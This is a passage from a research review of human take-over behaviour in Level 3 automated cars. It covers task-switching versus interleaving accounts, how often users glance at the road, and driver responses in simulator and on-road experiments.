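Darkness added between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds to take-over times, about as much as the choice of activity. The effect was not quite significant in the main analysis (p = 0.073) but was clearly significant once annual mileage was included (p = 0.009). Shi and Bengler suggest that people who came in the evening were tired after work, or saw less and felt less urgency. Participants rated Tetris and the film as more absorbing than the typing, but their ratings did not correlate with their take-over times.

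The experiment gives the prediction little support on take-over quality. The strongest accelerations did not differ significantly between activities. The time to collision with the inflatable car was longest after Tetris, with a median of two seconds against one second after the film, but this difference could also easily be chance (p = 0.30). One participant would have hit the inflatable car if the hidden driver had not stepped in. Each person met the car only once, after whichever activity came last, and usable data remained for only 24 people in three groups, so the experiment could detect only a very large difference.

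Nearly half of the participants with usable footage made mistakes like the student's after taking control, so Shi and Bengler considered whether inexperience was the cause. But each participant had been taught individually how to take over safely, had practised at least twice, and had probably received more take-over requests than they would in an hour of ordinary driving. Some still made these mistakes on their third ride.

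### A tablet and a laptop

The participants played Tetris on a tablet but watched the film and typed the summary on a convertible laptop. A laptop is usually heavier and takes more care to put into a box on the passenger seat. If handling accounts for the whole difference, results should be better with the tablet and equal for the two laptop activities, and they were.

The ranking by similarity fits less well. The reading and typing task resembles driving more than watching a film does, so it should have led to quicker take-overs. Take-overs after reading and typing were 0.08 seconds slower in the main analysis and 0.18 seconds faster in the full set of recorded times, and both differences are negligible.

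The size of the Tetris advantage also points towards handling. It is roughly half a standard deviation, about five times the average effect of similarity in the pooled studies and not far below the effect of having to put something away. It is also as large as the whole delay from a switch in the slowest laboratory experiments that Rubinstein and colleagues describe, although it is only the difference between two switches. Driving has more complicated rules than a sorting task, so the mental switch may well take longer, but a second is a lot to attribute to it.

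Shi and Bengler acknowledge that their activities may differ in more than mental demands, and ask for a replication with standardised tasks. Shi considers one such difference in the thesis. Moving pictures catch the eye more than text does, so Tetris and the film may have held people's attention differently from the typing. If so, the times for the film should have been similar to those for Tetris, but they were similar to those for the typing. This is a good answer to the objection about attention, but the same test does not rule out an effect of the devices, because the differences between them do match the differences in times. Neither the article nor the thesis discusses the devices.

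Shi calculates that the experiment, which detected no difference between film and typing, had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one observed, and that a reliable test would need more than 1,200 people. Shi concludes that the gap may be real but too small to matter in practice, and that a method for comparing activities should err towards predicting too many differences. That is sensible for safety, but it leaves Tetris as the only evidence for similarity. An experiment with all three activities on one tablet, or on a screen built into the car, would test the similarity at little extra expense.

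Shi also holds that the result contradicts the resource account. But Wickens's theory concerns tasks that overlap in time, and there is little or no overlap when a player drops the tablet at the request. If the theory does not apply to a switch, as Shi and Bengler argue, then a quick switch is weak evidence against it. The result would be evidence against the view that the user continues some part of the driving during the game, but only if handling does not explain it. Vogelpohl and colleagues found that people took over equally fast after Tetris and after reading the news, which supports neither prediction.

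### A switch with nothing to compare it to

To measure a switch cost, researchers need people who repeat the same task. Nobody can repeat the driving task at Level 3, because the car drives before the request and the person drives afterwards. Shi and Bengler accept this, and propose to approximate a repetition with an activity that makes similar demands to driving. But this assumes that similar demands lead to a low switch cost, which the experiment was meant to test. Without a true repetition, researchers can use the experiment to rank activities, but not to determine how much of the six or seven seconds is switch cost and how much is the time it ordinarily takes to look up and press a button.

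A better stand-in might be a user who only watches the road and is already identifying what matters for driving but not yet acting on it. The pooled studies include such users, who took over considerably faster than people who were busy. The track experiment had no such condition. Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, notes that experimenters ask people to do widely different things and have not agreed on what a task switch is, so laboratory psychology has no firm definition to borrow either.

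The account also assumes that the user has only one task before the request. The experiment could not test this, because the hidden driver could see the participants from behind and asked anyone who had left the activity for long to go back to it. Shi and Bengler concede that users may keep thinking about driving while the system is on, in which case they have two tasks, and leave the question to future studies. On an ordinary commute, nobody tells users to return to a film. They can look up whenever the car brakes or a scene ends, and may have switched between the film and the road many times before any request comes.

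## The view that the user goes back and forth between the two

Interleaving means going back and forth between two tasks with one in focus at a time. For example, a commuter might look up from a film when the car brakes, watch the traffic for a few seconds and return to the film. *Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) bases its account of the take-over on interleaving. It adapts Boehm-Davis and Remington's (2009) model of how people handle interruptions to a car that drives itself.

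Janssen and colleagues' version reverses the usual picture of distracted driving, in which a phone call interrupts the main task of driving. A Level 3 user may spend most of a trip on e-mail, and then the car interrupts the e-mail. They therefore advise researchers to stop calling driving the "primary" task and to use plainer descriptions, such as "safety-critical" or "time-sensitive". In other settings, people tend not to drop their work the moment something interrupts them. They finish a sentence first, or find out what the interruption is about and then go back to the sentence. If Level 3 users treat a take-over request the same way, some delay is ordinary behaviour rather than carelessness.

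### Ten stages

The account divides the take-over and the later return to the activity into ten stages, starting from stage 0, in which the user is busy with the activity. Janssen and colleagues illustrate the stages with a Level 3 user who is answering e-mail on a tablet as the car approaches road works. The user has 30 seconds' warning in one version and 10 seconds' in the other.

| Stage | With 30 seconds | With 10 seconds |
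|---|---|---|
| 1. An alert sounds, or users interrupt themselves | The car gives an early alert | The car gives a last-minute alert |
| 2. Disengage from the activity for the first time | The user looks up from the e-mail | The user looks up from the e-mail |
| 3. Orient to the driving | The user sees that two lanes merge, over a kilometre ahead | The user sees the road works but misses the merge |
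| 4. Suspend the activity | The user writes the last two sentences, glancing at the road, and sends the e-mail | The user drops the tablet in the middle of the e-mail |
| 5. Take control | The user presses a button | The user presses a button |
| 6. Drive | The user passes the merge and the road works steadily | The user struggles to stay in lane, brakes hard and nearly crashes |
| 7. Stop driving | The user drives on for a bit, then hands back control | The user hands back control as soon as possible |
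| 8. Disengage from the traffic | The user watches for a while to check that the car is driving | The user looks away quickly |
| 9. Orient to the activity | The user opens the e-mail program, still looking up at times | The user rereads the e-mail from the top |
| 10. Resume the activity | The user starts a new e-mail | The user writes the last two sentences |

Interleaving can occur between stages 2 and 5, when the user may return to the e-mail several times before giving it up, and between stages 7 and 10, when the car is driving again but the user does not yet fully trust it. Researchers can find the boundaries of the first period with an eye tracker and a record of key presses, because stage 3 begins with the first look at the road and stage 4 with the last moment spent on the activity.

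Both trips and their outcomes are invented. The comparison also slightly favours the longer warning. In that version, the road works are still three kilometres away when the alert sounds. At 120 km/h, the car covers that distance in 90 seconds, so the user has about a minute to settle into driving after the 30 seconds are up. In the version with the shorter warning, the road works begin just as the time runs out.

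The example is more useful for showing which stage a short warning would disrupt. The user still has to go through every stage, but has time for only a glance in stage 3, when people work out what the traffic is doing. Work on the e-mail also gets worse, because the user broke off in mid-thought.

Two of the stages rest on assumptions that may not hold. Stage 1 assumes that the user takes in the alert, but Janssen and colleagues cite brain research by van der Heiden and colleagues (2018) suggesting that people respond less to unexpected sounds while an automated car drives them. This matters because the standard relies on the user being receptive to alerts. The activity's influence may also continue after Stage 4. Strayer and colleagues (2015) found that people driving by hand still reacted more slowly than normal up to 27 seconds after using a device in the car, though Janssen and colleagues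 would like to see this result replicated. Some drivers, including several of Wandtner's typists, only pause the activity and then resume it while steering.

### Looking up unprompted

Users can also interrupt themselves. In another invented example, a Level 3 user notices that drizzle has turned into heavy rain, finishes an e-mail, puts the tablet aside and watches the road. The car is following the one in front closely, so the user sets a longer gap, watches until satisfied and returns to e-mail, looking up now and then.

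Nobody knows how often people switch back and forth like this in automated cars. González and Mark (2004) found that office workers caused about half of their interruptions themselves. Janssen and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating knowledge of multitasking and interruptions across different perspectives and research methods*, list some reasons people do so: they are bored, they feel they are making too little progress, or they hope another task will tell them something useful. A Level 3 user stuck on a dull report would presumably look at the road more often than one absorbed in a game. When a take-over request came, that user would already know something about the traffic and could probably get through the later stages of the take-over faster.

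*Interrupted by my car?* includes Level 3 among the levels at which the driver must actively monitor the car, so self-interruption may be necessary. J3016 does not require this, so looking up unprompted is a habit that may help, but not a duty. In the rain example, the user is doing the system's work, since keeping a safe gap is part of the driving task.

When people choose when to change task, they tend to wait for a natural breakpoint, the end of one part of a task. Phoning someone, for instance, has breakpoints after opening the phone application, after finding the name and after selecting the right number. In laboratory and office studies, people who broke off at such points felt less stress and had less to keep in mind. They also found it easier to resume, because they could begin a new step instead of reconstructing a half-finished one.

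These benefits apply mainly to the e-mail. Breakpoints have drawbacks as well as benefits for the driving, because a user who is two sentences from the end of an e-mail will want to finish it first. People can also become so fixed on a task that they stay with it when something more urgent comes up, which psychologists call cognitive lock-up. An activity with no particular goal, such as scrolling through a feed, may have no obvious stopping point.

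Janssen and colleagues conclude that users should respond immediately by default at Level 3 and have more freedom to decide when to respond only at Level 4. In their own successful example, a Level 3 user finishes the e-mail first, which fits that rule only if looking up counts as responding. They would resolve the conflict by warning users early enough to reach a breakpoint and still have time to look around. This assumes that people spend the extra time looking around.

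### Nineteen students and a guessing game

*How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?* (Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test of the ten stages, which team members Janssen and Kun had helped to devise. Nineteen students aged 18 to 22 sat at a desk with three screens, a gaming wheel and pedals. In a driving game, a car drove itself along an empty country road for 100 seconds at a time while the students typed yes-or-no questions on a laptop to guess which of 18 household objects an experimenter had in mind.

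A voice then announced a narrow road and a merge ahead. Students took control by pressing the space bar, and had 15 seconds to do so in one condition and 30 in the other. If they had not taken over with eight seconds left, an emergency alert followed.

Nagaraju and colleagues sorted the take-overs by whether the student's first look at the road came before or after their last look at the laptop or key press in the game. Students who went back to the game after looking at the road were interleaving, and those who did not were following what they call the suspension pattern. "Suspension" has a narrower meaning here than in the ten stages, where everyone eventually suspends the activity.

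Students interleaved in 71 of the 110 take-overs (65 per cent). They did so in 49 per cent of the take-overs with 15 seconds and 80 per cent of those with 30 seconds. The table shows what they did with the game after the first alert.

| What the student did | 15 seconds (55 take-overs) | 30 seconds (55 take-overs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped playing at once | 19 | 12 |
| Played on but made no guess | 29 | 19 |
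| Made a guess, then stopped | 7 | 13 |
| Made a guess and began a new game | 0 | 11 |

Eight of the 19 students started the 11 new games. They had reached the clearest breakpoint that the game offers and still had time left, but they kept playing. So some people use a longer time budget to start something else, not only to finish what they are doing.

Students took over after an average of 9.8 seconds with the short budget and 19.2 seconds with the long one. The increase came from students who interleaved, since those who followed the suspension pattern took about equally long with either budget. Students took over before the limit in 91 of the 110 cases, which Nagaraju and colleagues regard as a sign of engagement. The other 19 cases, about one in six, seem more important, because the simulated car switched to manual driving although nobody had accepted control.

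It is doubtful how far this result carries over to a real car, because six of the 19 students had no driving licence, the road was empty, and the alert always came after 100 seconds. The experiment shows that people can treat a take-over request as an interruption they may put off, but the 65 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often drivers will do so.

### Texting on a straight road

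The same University of New Hampshire laboratory then ran two experiments in a better simulator. In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024) tested 24 licensed drivers in each, mostly young college students. The simulator had a motion system, and participants wore an eye tracker. The road was a straight two-lane highway in daylight, and the only other vehicle was a car ahead travelling at a constant 105 km/h. Participants drove for a minute, then texted on a handheld phone for a minute while the car drove, and then heard a take-over request that gave them either ten or 30 seconds to respond. Those given 30 seconds got a second alert when ten were left. If participants did nothing, the automation switched itself off when the time ran out.

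The first experiment used three kinds of text conversation, in which participants read short news items and answered questions about them, recalled personal facts such as the surname of their first boss, or wrote directions from one place to another. Ch and colleagues expected that these might make different mental demands and so change how people took over. They found no such effect, but the time budget did matter. The estimated probability of interleaving was 3 per cent with a budget of ten seconds and 11 per cent with 30 seconds.

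In the second experiment, participants played the guessing game by text message, guessing fruit and vegetables or animals. Before each drive the experimenter told them to put either the driving or the game first. Ch and colleagues report the results as log-odds. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the log-odds. For participants who put driving first and had ten seconds, x is −2.99, which gives about 5 per cent. For those who put the game first, x is 1.63 higher, at −1.36, which gives 20 per cent. The table compares the results of all three experiments.

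| Experiment | Short budget | Interleaved | Long budget | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraju and colleagues, guessing game on a laptop | 15 s | 49% | 30 s | 80% |
| Ch and colleagues, text conversations | 10 s | 3% | 30 s | 11% |
| Ch and colleagues, guessing game, driving first | 10 s | 5% | 30 s | 46% |
| Ch and colleagues, guessing game, game first | 10 s | 20% | 30 s | 44% |

Telling drivers to put driving first, as an owner's manual might, made them less likely to go back to the phone when time was short, but not when they had plenty of time. It did not significantly change how soon they looked at the road or took control.

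Participants were also significantly more likely to complete an item before driving if they had already asked three or more questions about it when the request came than if they had asked one or two. Those who were between items tended not to start another, unlike the eight students in the earlier experiment. Ch and colleagues point out that finishing the item first is dangerous because a player who feels close to the answer does not know how many more questions it will take.

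### Looking early or looking late

More time made interleaving more common in every comparison, but the rates when people had 30 seconds range from 11 to 80 per cent. The activity probably explains much of this variation. In the guessing game, players type a question and can look up while they wait for somebody to answer. The text conversations came from an online survey, so participants had nobody to wait for. The alerts also differed. Nagaraju and colleagues used a voice alert that described the road ahead, while Ch and colleagues used one that told people to take over within 30 seconds, which sounds more like an order.

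The definition may also include behaviour that is not really interleaving. Anyone who looked up and then glanced down to put the phone on the stool beside the seat might count as going back to the activity, because their gaze returned to the phone. Shi and Bengler's student with the laptop would probably count too.

A more interesting difference is when people first looked at the road. The next table gives the average times in the two experiments by Ch and colleagues, adjusted for the time budget and the type of text or the priority. The third row is the difference between the first two.

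| | Texting: suspension | Texting: interleaving | Game: suspension | Game: interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 7.3 s | 1.4 s | 10.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Taking control | 8.0 s | 11.9 s | 11.8 s | 13.3 s |
| Time between the two | 0.8 s | 10.5 s | 1.6 s | 9.9 s |
| Variation in lane position | 20.4 cm | 19.5 cm | 17 cm | 18 cm |

In the first experiment, people in the "suspension" group kept their eyes on the phone or elsewhere for another seven seconds on average after the request sounded, although the name suggests that they put the phone down at once. They then looked up and took control in under a second. At 105 km/h the car covered about 210 metres before they looked up and another 23 before they took control. These averages combine the 10-second and 30-second budgets, and people presumably looked up earlier with the shorter one. Something similar seems to have happened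 in the earlier experiment. With the 15-second budget, students went on playing in 36 take-overs but interleaved in only about 27, so in at least nine they must have looked at the road only after they finished playing.

Interleavers, by contrast, looked at the road almost at once, went back to the phone, and took control later, after roughly ten seconds in which they could look up again. People who suspended the activity took over almost four seconds sooner, but they had far less time to see the road before they had to drive on it. A driver can therefore take over quickly while knowing almost nothing about the traffic. The stage account is more useful here than take-over time alone because it separates the first look from the moment of control.

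The switching account fits fairly well for drivers who suspended the non-driving task, since they did one task and then the other. On that account, though, identifying what is on the road takes time, and these drivers left themselves hardly any. Drivers who interleaved the tasks had the time, but each switch slowed them and they still had a half-written message in mind.

Variation in lane position during the first 30 seconds of driving did not differ significantly between the two patterns in either experiment. Speed varied slightly more after interleaving in the texting experiment (3.9 against 3.3 km/h), and the difference just missed significance. But the road was straight and the car ahead never braked, so a driver who had looked for less than a second could keep to the lane as well as one who had looked for ten seconds. Ch and colleagues think that interleavers' early looks might help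 in heavier traffic, which is plausible but untested.

Three other features of the experiments limit the comparison. First, drivers chose their own pattern, so careful and careless people may have ended up in different groups, although the analysis allows for stable differences between individuals. Second, interleaving was rare in the texting experiment. If the estimated probabilities are close to the actual shares, the times for interleavers there rest on some 25 to 30 take-overs. Third, the request always came after exactly a minute of automated driving, 18 times per person, so drivers who noticed this could plan for it, which commuters could not do.

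People may delay taking over more as they gain practice. In the simulator study *Interruption Management in the Context of Take-Over-Requests in Conditional Driving Automation* (2022), 30 students made two drives with varying alerts, time budgets and hazards. The most common response was to accept the request and start taking over immediately. The next most common was to refuse it at first but look at the road, which is how switching back and forth begins. On the second drive, students postponed taking control more, adapting to the time they had. Some misjudged the situation or trusted the car too much. If owners of Level 3 cars learn in the same way, the prompt responses of first-time participants will overstate how quickly owners take over.

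### A distraction after the request

Drivers in these experiments went back to the phone by choice, but the phone can also draw them back, for example by ringing just after the take-over request. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, in a laboratory at Ulm University where participants pressed buttons instead of driving.

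The 45 participants watched videos of a drive along an empty four-lane road. After a few seconds, a cue appeared that stood for the take-over request. An informative cue indicated whether they would have to change lane or speed, while a neutral one indicated only that something was coming. In half of the trials, they then had to decide whether a string of letters was a German word before they could go on. This task stood for the phone call. Then a sign showed the new lane or speed, and they pressed a left or right button. For example, if the car was doing 80 km/h and the sign showed 60, the correct response was to press the left button, for slowing down.

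Berger and colleagues found that informative cues made responses 50 milliseconds faster without the word task and 37 milliseconds faster with it, so the interruption removed about a quarter of the benefit. They had reason to think that a precise request might leave an interrupted driver worse off than a vague one. In earlier laboratory work, people who had prepared for one task and then had to do another seemed to suppress the first, and more strongly when the cue had been clear.

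The loss of 13 milliseconds is statistically significant but tiny, since a car at 120 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time. It was absent at the start of the session and disappeared again with practice. The word task did not slow the responses overall. Participants took 31 milliseconds longer over the word when they already knew which change was coming, which suggests that they were holding the planned action in mind while doing the word task.

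A real interruption might do more harm than the one in the experiment, or less. Berger and colleagues expect more, because their participants knew that a word might appear, while a driver does not know when the phone will ring. But the participants had to answer the distraction first, and a driver can ignore a call. They also did not have to find a steering wheel, or look for other cars, since the videos contained none. The experiment supports the idea that going back to another task weakens what a person had prepared, and Berger and colleagues recommend muting calls during a take-over. It does not show how many seconds a real call would delay a driver.

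### Can one predict the back and forth?

If a take-over consists of stages, it should be possible to estimate when each one begins. Praetorius's master's thesis, *An Integrative Model of Drivers' Take-over Time in Semi-Automated Driving* (2020), tries to do this with results from earlier take-over experiments. For each stage, the model pools the published averages, giving larger groups more weight, and fits a curve with a long tail on the slow side, because most people respond quickly and a few take much longer. It then simulates thousands of take-overs by sampling from these curves. Janssen, Praetorius and Borst (2024), in *PREDICTOR*, released a version of the model as free software to which other researchers can add their own data.

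Across all the studies in the thesis, people first looked away from the activity after 0.5 seconds, looked at the road after 1.2 and took control after 2.6. They gave up the activity after 3.8 seconds, which would mean that the typical driver continued it after taking control, but this result is due to a single study that gave an alert 21 seconds ahead. Without that study, people gave up the activity after 1.4 seconds, only 0.2 seconds after first looking at the road, which leaves hardly any time for going back and forth. Praetorius attributes this to the short warnings in most take-over experiments, which leave people no chance to wait for a breakpoint in the activity.

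So most of the literature comes from conditions under which people can barely switch back and forth between tasks, and its averages may not describe a car that announces a take-over well in advance. The first look at the road came after 1.2 seconds in the pooled studies, but after more than seven seconds among participants in the texting experiment who suspended the task.

The pooled curves also include slow drivers whom an average hides. In the simulation, 7.9 per cent of drivers were not in control after five seconds, and 1.4 per cent were still not in control after eight. Those shares are probably somewhat too high for urgent requests, since some of the groups had longer time budgets. Janssen, Praetorius and Borst (2023), in *Predicting Human Interleaving Time in Semi-Automated Vehicles*, add that an alert in two forms, such as a tone with a symbol, speeds up the early stages, such as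 looking up, more than the later ones, so drivers are not in control much sooner.

The 2023 model estimates when stages begin, and "interleaving time" is the time between them. Despite the work's title, the model does not predict whether a given driver will go back to the phone, or how often. By default it also draws each stage separately, so it does not capture the link Ch and colleagues found between an early first look and a late take-over. A model of the choice to go back would need the factors that influenced people in their experiments, such as the time left, the instructions and how close they were to finishing.

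After a request, the interleaving account holds for some drivers and some time budgets, but nearly everybody made a single, late switch when they had ten seconds and a text to answer. Whether people also go back and forth during the long stretch before any request is arguably more important, since a user who had been looking up every minute or so would already have some picture of the traffic. Janssen and colleagues think it would be good for users to look at the road now and then while the car drives, but warn against assuming that they do. To study how people build up a picture of the traffic, they suggest reviving a method from 1967, in which Senders and colleagues covered drivers' eyes with a visor and measured how soon they pressed a button to see the road again. The New Hampshire participants wore eye trackers throughout their drives, but the published analyses cover only where they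 looked after the request.

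## Whether Level 3 users go on watching the road

A Level 3 user may watch a film for twenty minutes before the car issues a take-over request. The two-task view and the switching view differ on whether the road competes with the film for the user's attention during that time. Cameras and eye trackers can show whether the user keeps looking up at the road, but this is only partial evidence of attention, because a person can look at the road while thinking about something else.

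### How much people look up

Some of the best evidence from real traffic comes from Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*. They put 30 Volvo employees in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle on a ring road in Gothenburg for four automated stretches of four to six minutes each. Participants could bring a phone, a magazine or anything else, and the researchers told them they were not responsible for the driving while the system was on. They had six seconds to take over after a request. Pipkorn and colleagues liken the system to Level 4, but someone who must take over within six seconds of a request has the role of a Level 3 user.

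In the half minute before each take-over request, participants had their eyes on the road ahead for a median of 41 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent when they drove by hand. The length of their glances away changed even more. In manual driving, 98 per cent of these glances lasted two seconds or less, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. In automated driving, 38 per cent lasted more than two seconds, 7 per cent lasted more than 20, and one lasted about five minutes, nearly a whole automated stretch. Participants could see the head and shoulders of the hidden driver, whom the researchers had described as a safety measure, and this may have made them more willing to look away than they would be alone.

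People look up at the road far less when given an absorbing task. Klingegård, Andersson and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers' Ability to Engage in a Non-Driving Related Task*, gave ten people three minutes of timed puzzles on a tablet in a similar car, on two days about a week apart. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, analysed data from 89 people who copied sentences and searched the web on the central display of a simulated Mercedes at about 120 km/h.

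| | Setting | Activity | Time with eyes on the road | Looks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, public road | Anything, or nothing | 41% (median) | 38% longer than 2 s |
| Klingegård and colleagues | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, public road | Timed puzzles | Under 20% in every drive, under 2% in half of them | 60% longer than 4 s |
| Zeeb and colleagues | Simulator | Typing and web searches | About 7% (mean) | 12.6 s on average at the display |

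The looks at the road were also very short, averaging 0.6 seconds in the simulator. In the puzzle study, 95 per cent lasted less than a second. Zeeb and colleagues had expected to find a limit to how long people would go without looking at the road, like the limit of about two seconds reported for manual driving, but they found none.

Klingegård and colleagues' set-up is closer to Level 4 than Level 3, because the driver had about 35 seconds to respond to a take-over request and the car would have kept driving without a response. In both of the lower rows, the experimenters encouraged people to work on the task. The 41 per cent in the top row is closer to what people do when left to choose, but it doesn't describe any one person well.

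### Some people watch and some don't

In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, the share of time participants looked at the road varied widely, with standard deviations of 31 to 38 percentage points. Some looked at the road most of the time and others hardly at all.

The same split appears in a car that really drove itself. Liu, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers' engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, analysed film of members of the public in a Level 3 test car on a motorway near a European city. Each of the 79 participants made three trips, with a safety driver in the passenger seat who had a second steering wheel and pedals. On the first trip, the researchers told participants they could do whatever they liked while the car drove. On the third, they encouraged an activity such as reading or playing on a phone. The researchers coded 126 complete recordings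 with at least two long automated stretches. In 57 of them the person took up no activity, and in another 23 they did so only for spells of under a minute. In the other 46, which came from 32 people, an activity lasted longer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that about 40 per cent of participants (32 of 79) were willing to take up a non-driving activity for at least a minute. The true share may be higher, because the 79 include people whose recordings the coders never watched. Still, many people clearly didn't read while the car drove itself, even though they were allowed to.

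Those who took up an activity spent a total of 425 minutes on it. In 107 of those minutes they did not look away from the phone or book once. In the other 318 they looked up at least once, sometimes at the road and sometimes at the dashboard. Older people looked up more often than younger ones, and men more often than women, though only seven of the 32 were women.

Zeeb and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their drivers into three groups by the number of looks at the display in the last minute before a take-over and the longest look away from the road. The grouping was fairly stable, with two-thirds of drivers in the same group after 19 minutes of automation and after 26. Age, sex, mileage and experience with driver assistance did not distinguish the groups, so they probably differ in something Zeeb and colleagues didn't measure, such as personality or driving style.

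Drivers seem to watch the road less with practice. In Gothenburg the median share of time spent looking at the road was 56 per cent before the first take-over request and between 25 and 34 per cent before the next three, but people varied so much that the fall was not statistically reliable. The five puzzle-solvers who looked up most on the first day all looked up less on the second. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Metz and colleagues (2021) in which people came to trust the system more and watch the road less over six sessions on different days. None of these studies covers more than a few hours of use per person.

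### What makes people look up

Liu and colleagues compared people's looks with the car's speed, minute by minute. People looked up more often and for longer in minutes when the speed varied more. A rise of 10 km/h in the standard deviation of speed multiplied the number of looks by about 1.4 (e^0.34, from a log-scale coefficient of 0.034 per km/h) and made each look about 1.1 seconds longer, on top of an average of roughly three seconds. Average speed mattered much less, as driving 10 km/h slower lengthened each look by only 0.03 seconds.

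The researchers took changes in speed as a sign of busy traffic because they could not use film of the road. A simpler explanation is that people looked up because they felt the car brake. Participants in Klingegård and colleagues' study described it this way. One called looking up when the car slowed "a reflex", and some resented the interruption because it took time away from the puzzles. Others said they looked up now and then on purpose, and a few said they had stayed ready to act throughout.

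If the car's movements prompt most of the user's looks at the road, those looks are a sign of receptivity more than of monitoring. They help when the automation brakes for a hazard, because the user is looking at the road before any take-over request sounds, but not when the automation fails to brake for one.

There is less evidence on whether people refuse or drop an activity when traffic changes, but it suggests that refusing a new activity is easier than dropping one already begun. Wandtner's drivers sometimes refused a badly timed typing task, but mostly carried on with one they had started. Klingegård and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people took up other tasks mainly at low speed, but they say its drivers had to supervise the automation. In Liu and colleagues' recordings, people looked up when the speed changed, but the analysis does not cover how often they then put the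 phone away.

### Whether checking the road costs or gains anything

Wandtner's experiments did not settle whether staying ready to take over makes people worse at the activity. Klingegård and colleagues came close to testing this by having their ten participants do the puzzles both in the car and in an office. In three minutes, participants completed an average of 38.9 puzzles in the car, 33.9 of them correctly, and 36.2 in the office, 31.3 of them correctly. The researchers found no reliable difference in speed or accuracy on the second day, after participants had practised, but participants said working in the car was more stressful.

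Staying ready had no visible downside for the ten participants, but an experiment that small could have missed a modest effect. They also had little need to stay ready, because they were given 35 seconds' notice and assured that Volvo was responsible for safety. The same comparison with a ten-second time budget would be a much better test.

Zeeb and colleagues staged an emergency after 26 minutes. The SUV that the car was following swerved aside 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle. The take-over request sounded and the car began to brake gently. Drivers had between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds before a collision, and a line of cars in the next lane left braking as their only option. They had taken over twice before with 12 seconds to spare, so such short notice was new to them.

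| | Rarely looked up (20 drivers) | In between (36) | Often looked up (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road per minute | 1.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| Share of time on the road | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Longest look away | 44 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| Began braking after | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |
| Collided | 45% | not stated | 15% |

The drivers who rarely looked up braked 0.68 seconds later than those who often did, a delay in which the car travels about 20 metres. They also collided three times as often, mostly with cars in the next lane, presumably because they tried to steer around the obstacle. The difference in collisions across all three groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

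Drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had been looking at the display looked up after 0.69 seconds. Neither time differed reliably between drivers who had looked at the road often and those who had looked less, but the frequent lookers gained time to understand the scene. This fits a user who alternates between the display and the road and so already knows something about the traffic. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the activity alone determines how the take-over goes, since all the drivers had the same activity.

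Two things weaken this evidence. Drivers chose how often to look at the road, so those who looked often may be more careful people who would have braked earlier anyway. Also, 27 of the 89 were already looking at the road when the request sounded, far more than one would expect from people who spent 7 per cent of their time doing so, perhaps because the line of overtaking cars had caught their eye. If most of the 27 were frequent lookers, part of that group's advantage came from where they were looking at that moment, not from what they had learned earlier.

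### What owners do

All of these people were trying a system for a day or a few days, usually with a researcher in the car. Owners who use one every week might look at the road much less, or they might learn which stretches to watch. No glance data from owners of Level 3 cars seem to be available, even from 2025 and 2026. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, says it could not capture the effect of long-term monitoring because its automated stretches lasted only several minutes.

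Such data may not arrive soon, because there are few owners to study. *Autonomous Driving* (heise online, February 2026) reports that only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3 in Germany. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for it since March 2024. Mercedes had already backed away from it with the revised S-Class. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW no longer offers it in the updated 7 Series and blames weak demand, though development continues.

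Researchers know much more about Level 2. For the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US road safety agency NHTSA lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each and recorded more than 70,000 miles with both steering and speed under automatic control. The drivers did other things at the wheel, but the automation did not increase this. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the insurer-funded US institute IIHS, describes drivers who became less attentive as they grew familiar with their systems. Because these results differ, they don't support a firm forecast for Level 2, let alone for Level 3.

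### Failures without a warning

It matters most whether anyone is watching when a failure is silent, because the user then gets no time to catch up.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, staged such failures in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. Thirty drivers each made two automated motorway trips of about 12 minutes at 70 mph, and the automation switched itself off six times on each trip. Each time, the steering wheel moved by 0.2 degrees and a dashboard symbol changed, but no warning sounded. On one trip, drivers only had to read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept them looking ahead. On the other, they also had to repeatedly find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid on a centre-console screen, with a score to beat.

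Drivers noticed and corrected all 360 failures, but they took 2.18 seconds on average with the arrows and 1.49 without. (The article's text swaps these two means, but everything else in it makes clear that the arrows slowed people down.) The car's centre crossed into the next lane 50 times, 35 of them with the arrows. That is roughly one failure in five with the arrows, against one in twelve when drivers only read the signs.

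Before a failure, about a third of drivers' fixations were on the road when they had to find arrows, and three-quarters when they did not. Watching the road did not always keep them in lane, since 15 of the lane excursions happened on the trip without arrows.

Drivers were also slower to respond on straight roads (2.41 seconds) than in bends (1.52 seconds). In a bend the car starts to leave its lane at once, while on a straight road there is almost nothing to see or feel. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened in bends, where a late correction has worse consequences.

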